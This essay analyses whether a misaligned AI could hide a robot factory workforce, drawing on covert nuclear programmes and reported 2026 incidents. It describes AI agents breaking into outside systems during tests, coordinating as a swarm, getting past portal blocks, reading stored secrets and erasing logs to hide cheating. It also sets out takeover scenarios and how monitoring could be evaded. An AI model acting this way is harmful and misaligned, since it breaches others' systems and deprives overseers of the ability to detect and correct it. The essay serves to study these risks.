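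That conclusion probably applies even more strongly to a robot factory, which must accommodate 5,000 workers and doesn't need a data center's cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. If the company assembled its robots in a rented warehouse, an analyst who followed this advice would rule the building out. The analyst would also have no cleared land or new roof to help date the plant. The cars outside would show roughly how many people worked there, but not what they were making.

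### Searching for a site and watching one

The Federation also says that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch. One reason is the number of other buildings. Suppose a program checks a million industrial buildings for one hidden plant and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one. If a tip had already narrowed the search to ten buildings, the same program would have less than a 1% chance of raising any false alarm.

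Searching a large area also costs far more than monitoring known sites. Photographing a million square kilometres once would cost $15 million at the lowest price the Federation gives. Photographing three known sites every month for two years would take 72 images, which would cost $72,000 at $1,000 each.

In the reference case, the company's three sites are public from the first day, so anyone who became suspicious could watch them cheaply. The two factories would probably look much as the company described them. The server site is more likely to look wrong, because an analyst can estimate its power and compare it with what a robot maker might need to run its business and train its robots' software. An estimate off by a factor of two would still reveal a site ten times too large. However, the analyst would first need a reason to look at a maker of warehouse robots.

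## How long did secret nuclear plants stay hidden, and what exposed them?

Governments have had strong reasons to look for secret nuclear plants since the 1940s, and they have used satellites, spies and inspectors to find them. These plants are a good test of how long a large site can stay hidden when capable people are searching for it.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or uranium highly enriched in uranium-235. Making either material is the hardest step in building a bomb. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build bombs, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts material from the sites a country has declared.

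Most of the dates below come from "Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials", a chapter in the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). The Syrian case comes from Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The delay runs from the first date in each row to public exposure.

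| Site | Work under way by | First detection | Public exposure | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | Late 1950s | American photographs, late 1950s | 1986, for the weapons work | Nearly 30 years | A technician, Mordechai Vanunu |
| South Africa's weapons programme | 1977 | A Soviet satellite found a test site, 1977 | 1993 | 16 years | The government's own announcement |
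| Yongbyon reactor, North Korea | Early 1980s | American satellites, early in construction | By July 1989 | Six to nine years | Press reports of an American briefing |
| Calutron sites, Iraq | 1980s | Suspicion of a weapons programme, but not of calutrons | 1991 | Up to ten years | Inspectors, after a war |
| Natanz, Iran | 1995, for the centrifuge programme | First reports of that programme, 1995 | August 2002 | At least seven years | An Iranian opposition group |
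| Syria's reactor | Unclear | Israel, before it bombed the site | After the bombing | Unclear | The bombing, then an IAEA investigation |

Governments usually knew about secret plants long before the public did. According to the National Academies, American intelligence learned of every known nuclear weapons programme well before the country running it had a bomb. It had identified the main Soviet plants by 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. It identified the Chinese enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first test, but underestimated the plant's capacity and thought the plant would not operate for another three years.

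The table leaves out any plant that nobody has found, but Baker gives two reasons to expect few of these. States often want others to know about their nuclear weapons, for deterrence or prestige, and a change of leaders or incentives can lead a government to reveal an old programme. Neither reason applies to a misaligned AI, which would gain nothing by announcing its robots early and would have no successor with a motive to reveal the project.

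### Iraq's calutrons

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research complex south of Baghdad. Iraq then pursued enriched uranium and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), deliberately tried to depend less on foreign suppliers. Its main method was the calutron, the same kind of machine that young women had operated at Oak Ridge forty years earlier.

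*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. That workforce is more than five times as large as the one in the reference case. It is unclear how many of these people knew what the uranium was for.

A map in Physics Today (1992) shows how Iraq divided its nuclear weapons work among four sites. Iraq ran experiments at Tuwaitha, planned to produce uranium on an industrial scale at Tarmiya and a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, and designed the bomb at Al Atheer.

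IAEA inspectors were visiting Tuwaitha during these years. Baker reports that the secret programme operated next to the declared buildings, in ones the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the war, the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar repeatedly told inspectors that Iraq had followed all the rules for its declared reactor, but even if true, this did not apply to the secret programme.

Allied aircraft bombed Tuwaitha during the 1991 Gulf War, and Ash Sharqat was also left in ruins when it was about 85% complete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lethal Ambition*. The National Academies count this as an intelligence success because the United States had identified and destroyed key Iraqi facilities. But Baker writes that the programme came to light only through the coalition's victory, and the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the calutrons the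 biggest shock of the inspections that followed. These accounts are compatible if military planners knew the buildings mattered but not what was inside them. In that case, Iraq had lost the first of the four secrets, the plants' existence, but kept much of the second, their purpose.

The ceasefire gave inspectors far more access than before, and a defector had reportedly told them what to look for at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. Iraq still resisted, and in June 1991 officials denied the second inspection team access to sites, according to the IAEA (1992). Iraqis had also levelled buildings at Tuwaitha and scattered the equipment. They described the buildings there as machine shops or a place for maintaining trucks, and said that Ash Sharqat was for putting a protective coating on pipes. Inspectors eventually found the calutrons' huge magnet poles, which were hard to reconcile with these explanations.

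Iraq had enriched little uranium by the time the war began. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that eight large separators were then in limited operation at Tarmiya, and that workers were preparing for another 17. Iraq said it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% at Tuwaitha, and about 685 grams at 3% at Tarmiya. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms, so Iraq had less than 0.3% of what it needed. Davis and Kay's estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough therefore depended on plants that were only just starting up.

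Iraq's secret calutron programme might not have stayed hidden once it reached full production. The National Academies note that calutron plants release much more uranium than modern centrifuge plants do, and consider it very unlikely that a state able to build centrifuges would choose calutrons for a secret programme. Iraq still hid its calutrons for years, and uranium traces can expose a plant only if somebody collects a sample in the right place.

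### A reactor that satellites saw early

US satellites detected North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon early in its construction in the 1980s. In 1986 they showed steam rising from the cooling tower, which meant the reactor was shedding heat and therefore running.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off signing the required inspection agreement until 1992. In the meantime, American analysts identified a building where they suspected North Korea separated plutonium from used fuel, and a site where they thought it had hidden the waste. South Korean media reported on the suspected plant first, and by July 1989 American newspapers were describing a briefing American officials had given South Korea about it. The public learned of the suspected plant at least three years after the United States knew the reactor was operating.

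When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, they found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Negotiations failed, and North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Early detection did not stop the project, because other governments had no easy way to close a plant on North Korean territory.

Israel also restricted foreigners' access to a plant they already knew about. American scientists inspected Dimona roughly once a year from 1961 to 1969, but the Israelis never let them into most of the key areas, and the two governments then agreed to end the visits. According to the National Academies, these refusals removed any remaining doubt about what Dimona was for. A robot company that turned away a safety inspector would also look suspicious, and the inspector could come back with a warrant.

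### What the inspectors missed

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while under the IAEA's older inspection agreements, and the agency did not notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea for a weapons programme. Israel bombed a facility in Syria several years before the agency concluded that the facility had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor.

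The inspectors did much better at declared sites. Baker found that in about fifty years no state had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these agreements. States that wanted to cheat built secret plants elsewhere. The IAEA had no reliable way of finding these itself and relied mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Experts cited by Baker suggest that the diplomats who designed the system expected those agencies to find and report secret plants, although the evidence for this is thin.

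After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice. Baker knows of no major failure under these agreements, but adds that they are almost untested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under one, and the IAEA did discover undeclared nuclear activities there. Such investigations can be slow. In 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries that had both an Additional Protocol and the older kind of agreement for undeclared activities.

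Baker's findings seem to contradict the National Academies' judgment that a secret weapons programme "very likely would not escape early detection". But the Academies mostly looked at when American intelligence first learned that a country was trying to build a bomb, while Baker looked at whether inspectors noticed particular facilities. In Iraq, American intelligence learned of the bomb effort, but inspectors did not notice the facilities. The Academies' forecast also assumes an agreement that requires countries to declare every nuclear facility and lets foreign inspectors ask to visit any suspicious site, and no such agreement covers robot factories.

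### Heat, gas and people

The National Academies compare plants that could each make enough material for about ten bombs a year. A plutonium reactor of that size would produce about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites would detect it. A centrifuge plant would need about 10,000 centrifuges but only 300 kilowatts of electricity and 10,000 square metres of floor, which is normal for a large commercial building. Electricity records would be little help in finding it, because it would use less than 0.01% as much power as a city with a few gigawatts of demand.

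The gases and particles these plants release differ just as much. An IAEA study found that a sampler could detect krypton-85, a radioactive gas, more than 100 kilometres downwind of a small plant that separates plutonium. It estimated that a centrifuge plant producing 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram. A network of 26 sampling stations could detect a centrifuge plant of this size in only a tiny fraction of the Middle East. But inspectors inside a suspect building can wipe filter paper along a wall and very probably tell whether uranium has been enriched there.

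People are often a better source of information than instruments. The Academies think that a secret production programme would need at least several hundred workers, and that one leak or defection could expose it. South Africa's programme built six bombs and reportedly employed about 1,000 people in total, with no more than 300 at any one time. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining and processing that was not secret.

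The Academies also think it would be difficult for a state to deceive its workers about a plant's purpose where everybody knows that all nuclear work must be declared and inspected, because a worker who handled uranium at an undeclared site would know that something was wrong. A person fitting motors at the robot company would have no such rule to judge the job by.

### From uranium to computing power

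Some researchers have used the nuclear record to estimate how well governments could police an agreement to limit AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the scenario, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare. The danger is that one side would leave some chips undeclared.

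A passage from the scenario's supplement, quoted by a reader in an online discussion, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) if it began a year before the deal. This is the amount China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so the United States might still be suspicious. The estimate also assumes that both governments act competently. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

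In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, so 0.1% to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert project in one branch has the equivalent of about 500,000, or 0.25%. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, its data centers would give off about 500 megawatts of heat, twice as much as the plutonium reactor that the National Academies thought a state could not hide. But newer chips would need less power for the same computing, and the state could divide them among many sites. The heat would also look like that of any legal data center.

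Nuclear accounting helps explain why a small hidden share is hard to rule out. The National Academies imagine a state with 100 tonnes of nuclear material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tonnes with 95% confidence. The inspectors raise the alarm only if the declared amount falls below their range. A state that hid 0.4 tonnes would escape detection 94% of the time, and one that hid 2 tonnes would escape half the time. If inspectors could count a country's chips with the same accuracy, it could hide 0.4% of them with the same 94% chance of escaping detection. This is only an analogy, since nobody knows how accurately inspectors could count chips, and other evidence might expose the cheating.

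In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a noticeable physical presence and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a study of two leading AI models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms behind them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

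Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance, eight of them for secret projects. He puts whistleblowers first among these eight, and suggests financial rewards and asylum for their families. He also lists interviews and lie detectors. These methods could reveal little at a company where no human knows the secret. Intelligence gathering and search warrants, which Scher also suggests, might still work because they can turn up payments, messages and code.

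AI may change the contest between hiding and detection as well. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe it with a simple index:

advantage of the hider = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

Allison and Herzog start the ability to hide at 20 and the ability to detect at 50. The tools for hiding then improve along an S-shaped curve, driven by commercial demand for general-purpose AI, while detection improves in occasional jumps. The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog use the model to organise their argument rather than to make predictions. They make a stronger argument from history, which is that inspectors and intelligence agencies improved most after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. By that reasoning, a serious search for hidden robot factories probably won't begin until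 someone finds one.

### A company without a country

Every datable delay in the table is longer than the reference case's two years, and Iraq's workforce was much larger than the reference case's 5,000 people. Taken alone, this suggests that 5,000 people could build robots in secret for two years. But states ran these projects, and they controlled the territory, the police and the courts. Israel could keep inspectors out of part of a building, North Korea could delay them for years, and Iraq could threaten anyone who talked. A robot company has to let in fire inspectors, and its employees can resign and complain to a journalist.

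States could also keep building after a plant was partly exposed. American intelligence knew about Dimona and Yongbyon while they were under construction, but Israel and North Korea finished them. The robot company probably could not continue for years after the government learned what it was doing.

The company would have a different advantage, because its motors and gearboxes would be neither rare nor suspicious. Uranium and plutonium are rare, give off radiation and have few legitimate uses, so finding an undeclared container of either is evidence of a violation. Nuclear investigators also know what they are looking for, and many have spent their careers looking for it. The IAEA alone had about $150 million for verification in 2022.

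In some ways the company is more like a declared nuclear site than a secret one, since its factories are public and it hides what happens inside them. States seem to have avoided cheating at declared sites because inspectors were measuring the material there. Nobody makes comparable checks on the control software of warehouse robots. If regulators did, the company would have to deceive people trained to look for exactly what it was hiding.

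A robot factory also attracts more attention where advanced robots are rare. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that a covert project that had to build robots, and then use those to build more, would very likely be noticed in a world without advanced robotics. This is plausible if governments have banned or tightly limited such robots. The reference case instead assumes an economy where a company making thousands of warehouse robots is an ordinary business.

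## Would an AI keep the secret better than people have, and would exposure come in time?

The historical secret plants and companies all had human directors, who had to share the secret with other people to get anything done. A misaligned AI might not have to, and it could supervise its workers more closely than any human conspirator could. But it would have no police, army or territory of its own. Several AI systems took unauthorised actions in 2026, which gives some direct evidence of how well AI systems hide such actions and how quickly people notice them.

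### Doing without confidants

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power among many people. Advanced AI could remove this dependence. For example, a small group could use AI labour to develop new weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". The paper is about human leaders who use AI to seize power. At least one person, the leader, knows the plan for such a coup, whereas an AI acting for itself could keep its plan from every human.

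However, Forethought has in mind AI and robots that can do almost any job. The AI would need the secret workforce earlier, before it had those robots. Somebody would have to sign the lease, show the fire inspector round and repair the machines. These people wouldn't have to know the purpose of the work, but they would see more of it than a worker who fits motors. The person who does repairs may be the biggest risk to secrecy, because he often can't fix a fault without finding out what a part is for. If a robot behaved strangely in testing, he might look for the cause in the control software, where the back door would be.

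### A manager for every worker

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each of the 5,000 workers in the reference case could then have a separate AI manager, which could give him more attention than a human manager can give every worker. It could remember everything he had said, answer an awkward question immediately, and move him to another job before he saw two parts of the work that did not fit together.

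But the workers could talk to each other in the canteen or on their own phones. A team of 20 contains 190 pairs of people who might compare what they were told, and a workforce of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million. If the AI told each worker a different story, somebody would soon notice the mismatch. It would have to tell everyone much the same thing and so lose much of the advantage, although it could still choose the right moment and tone for each person.

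The copies would also have to avoid contradicting each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a service for storing software packages into a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they divided up the work, offered each other expertise and called themselves a "swarm". They also got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored requests to pause. Nobody had designed these agents to work together on the break-in, so a system built for cooperation would probably do better. But if copies gave factory workers conflicting instructions about the same part, the workers would probably mention it to each other.

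One of the agents reasoned that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from each other. This could make copies of an AI more dependable than human conspirators, since one copy can persuade another that has doubts. But an investigator might be able to persuade them too, which could make them less dependable.

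### Cover stories without a state

An AI could write a good cover story and keep thousands of documents consistent with it for years. This would probably help less than it seems to, because people have also written adequate cover stories. The Manhattan Project and Crypto AG kept their secrets partly because governments stepped in when the cover story failed, and a misaligned AI could not count on a government to do so.

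Organisations that see no reason to publicise a problem might accidentally help a misaligned AI keep its secret. In May 2026 Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a security test by Irregular, an Israeli start-up. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said that the companies had been told and that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no harm. It confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time it realised it had reached a real company, so the silence was not hiding a plot by the AI. But a business that noticed something odd about the AI running its factory might keep quiet for equally ordinary reasons.

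### Who can read whose messages

An AI that ran the company's email and phones could check every message for signs of suspicion. It might also look inside the investigators' systems. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into OpenAI's network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

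Investigators have AI as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the break-in "largely with AI of our own". OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

If the robot company's AI gave each of its 5,000 workers 10,000 words of instructions every working day, it would write about 25 billion words over two years. That is about 150 gigabytes of text, or roughly 0.0003% of what OpenAI is searching. Anyone who obtained the full record could have an AI read all of it.

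The records may also show intent, which human conspirators seldom write down. Many AI models reason in writing before they act. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the test would not reveal their cheating, and that their reasoning was "highly explicit" about this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had asked them to study only the week from 7 to 13 July.

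All this was possible because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. A misaligned AI that ran on its developer's machines would have the same weakness. If it ran on the robot company's own servers, at the third site of the reference case, it could delete its reasoning as it went. Investigators would then have to rely on evidence held by others, such as bank records, suppliers' emails and the workers' phones. An AI's ability to hide better than a human may therefore depend more on who owns the computers it runs on than on how clever it is.

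### When only the aim is secret

An AI might not need to hide its factories. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems openly design and run warehouses, factories, data centers and robots before anything bad happens. They also write most of the code and make most of the trades. He considers this the most likely route to catastrophe. People would hand over the work because AI did it well, and would understand less and less about how it was done. Christiano says he wouldn't know what was going on in an Amazon warehouse today but would trust that somebody did, whereas in the world he describes there might be nobody who did.

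AI systems would also do most of the monitoring, because events would move too fast for people to follow. A single AI that misbehaved would achieve little, since the others would oppose it or alert humans. So even a misaligned AI would have reason to behave well until a takeover could succeed. But many systems trained in the same way might share the same flaw, and they could all turn against humans at about the same time, once success looked likely. A war might trigger this by making it harder for people to notice and respond, or a few systems might start and others join in, as in a human revolt.

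The most serious objection to asking whether a secret workforce is possible is that a misaligned AI may not need one. In Christiano's scenario, the factories would be public, and everyone would know that AI ran them. The company would not need a front man, and the AI would not need a back door in the robots because it would already be operating them. The robots would do ordinary warehouse work until the AI put them to another use. Permits can show how many generators a site has, and satellite images can show how many cars are parked outside, but neither can show the AI's aim. Employees would know no more about that aim than anyone else.

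The objection depends on people giving AI that much control. Christiano calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and gives them a probability in the tens of percent. An AI that wanted robots before people gave it that control, or in a country that restricted AI control of factories, would still have something to hide. So might an AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year or two. Waiting looks safer for the AI, so a secret workforce makes sense mainly for one in a hurry.

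### What might give an aim away

Some evidence could still come from the AI systems themselves. Christiano thinks that if the danger is real, researchers have a very good chance of demonstrating it fairly convincingly in the laboratory. Forethought notes that experimenters have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. It recommends that developers audit their models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, but warns that such loyalties could be very difficult to detect.

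Other AI systems could act as witnesses if they did not share the misaligned AI's flaw. Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make a shared flaw less likely. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which casts some doubt on how independent the suppliers are. Part of the explanation, though, is how the models were tested. Engadget reports that Irregular worked with all four companies, and that Gemini reached the internet because Irregular had set up the test wrongly.

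Christiano also expected small, strange failures in the real world, such as an AI disabling a server. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. He feared that people would carry on regardless, but after that summer's incidents OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the break-in, and Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

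If developers respond to such failures by training the AI not to repeat them, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the bad behaviour that people would detect. Christiano does not know which is more likely, so a fall in incidents after retraining would be hard to interpret. Training can also encourage bad behaviour by accident. Axios reports that some of OpenAI's models received rewards after getting answers by exploiting security flaws, which may have made them more likely to do it again.

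### A race between detection and completion

Whether an AI builds in secret or in the open, exposure is useful only if it comes early enough:

time to notice + time to attribute + time to act < time to finish

Noticing means seeing that something is wrong, attributing means finding out that a misaligned AI is responsible, and acting means stopping it. Suppose a customer of the robot company reports something strange after 12 months, investigators take six more to trace it to the AI, and a court takes another three to close the factories. The authorities would have acted after 21 months, within the two-year deadline. But the company planned to make 10,000 robots in its first year and 20,000 in its second, so at a steady pace within each year it would already have made about 25,000 of the 30,000. The authorities would also have to recover those from the customers' warehouses.

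Timing matters even more in a longer project. If output went on doubling, the company would have made about 1.27 million robots after seven years. Exposure one year earlier would leave it with about 630,000, and exposure four years earlier with about 70,000. Rapid growth therefore helps investigators who start early, because they have few robots to find and confiscate, but each year of delay roughly doubles that number.

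The AI could also move the finish line. If it learned of an investigation, it might act at once with whatever robots it had.

### The delays in 2026

The table gives the delays for four groups of unauthorised acts by AI agents, counted from the break-in. The exact dates of the Anthropic and Google incidents are not public, so those rows give ranges.

| Incident | Time to notice | Time to attribute | Time to act | Time until the public knew |
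|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | At most 5 days at Hugging Face, 8 at OpenAI | 9 days | 8 days to start stopping the tests, 14 to halt the model | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal, from 19 June | At most 54 days at OpenAI, 84 at the agency | At most 54 days | 83 days to warn the agency | 97 days |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | 12 to 16 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
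| Google's tests, from May | 7 to 13 weeks, if Google first heard from Irregular | The same | Gemini stopped by itself | About four months |

The first row makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because its agents had been breaking the rules since May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June a security alert led other staff to the board, but they decided the test did not have to stop. After the outage in early July, the company repaired the package service and restarted its tests. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the outage did not realise the message board existed. For about eight weeks, different people at the company had each known part of the story, which had much the same effect as compartmentalization, though nobody had planned it.

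It took evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI to trace the break-in at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had broken in, nobody had yet connected it with OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored with another service. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A customer of the robot company and a supplier might similarly each hold half of the evidence, but neither would have an obvious reason to contact the other.

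OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. Within hours, its staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 of the places where the agents left messages. But stopping an AI means finding every copy of it and anything it has left for others to use. OpenAI did not find and shut down one remaining version from the same family of models until 29 July, and a different model had used key material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access.

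Exposure took much longer in the Medicare case. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into its statistics portal early on 19 June. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent found a way around the portal's repeated blocks and that the government's systems did not detect the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. An OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, later agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered" (Information Age, 2026).

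Most of these discoveries followed from the first one. The evidence had been in the logs for months, but nobody had looked for it. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic started on 23 July and suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins at three organisations (Fortune, 2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the AI companies concerned in late July. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review, which now goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

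Better monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let OpenAI tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. This is the company's own account, and it had just promised to report incidents sooner, so the alarm may not be the only reason for the faster report.

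### From servers to factories

These delays are an imperfect guide to a robot factory. A break-in can be over within an hour, so discovering it 83 days later is far too late to prevent it. But 83 days is only about a ninth of the reference case's two years, so if people noticed a hidden factory that quickly, they would have plenty of time to act.

They would probably notice a factory much later than a stolen password, if at all. Using a stolen password breaks the rules immediately, and software can be set to detect it. The robot company's purchases, wages and building permits would all be legal, so they wouldn't set off an alarm. The agents of 2026 were also easy to notice. According to OpenAI, they were trying to pass a test, not carry out a long-term plan, and they brought down the service they were using to communicate. An AI deliberately hiding a plan would presumably be more careful,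 and if any agent was that careful in 2026, its work is missing from the table.

Acting on a discovery would also take longer. OpenAI could stop its own tests without asking anyone, but closing a factory means going to court against an owner who may honestly believe he makes warehouse robots, and who has 5,000 employees to speak up for him. On the other hand, once investigators knew which factories mattered, they could still find them, because an AI can't move an assembly line in minutes the way it can copy itself to another computer.
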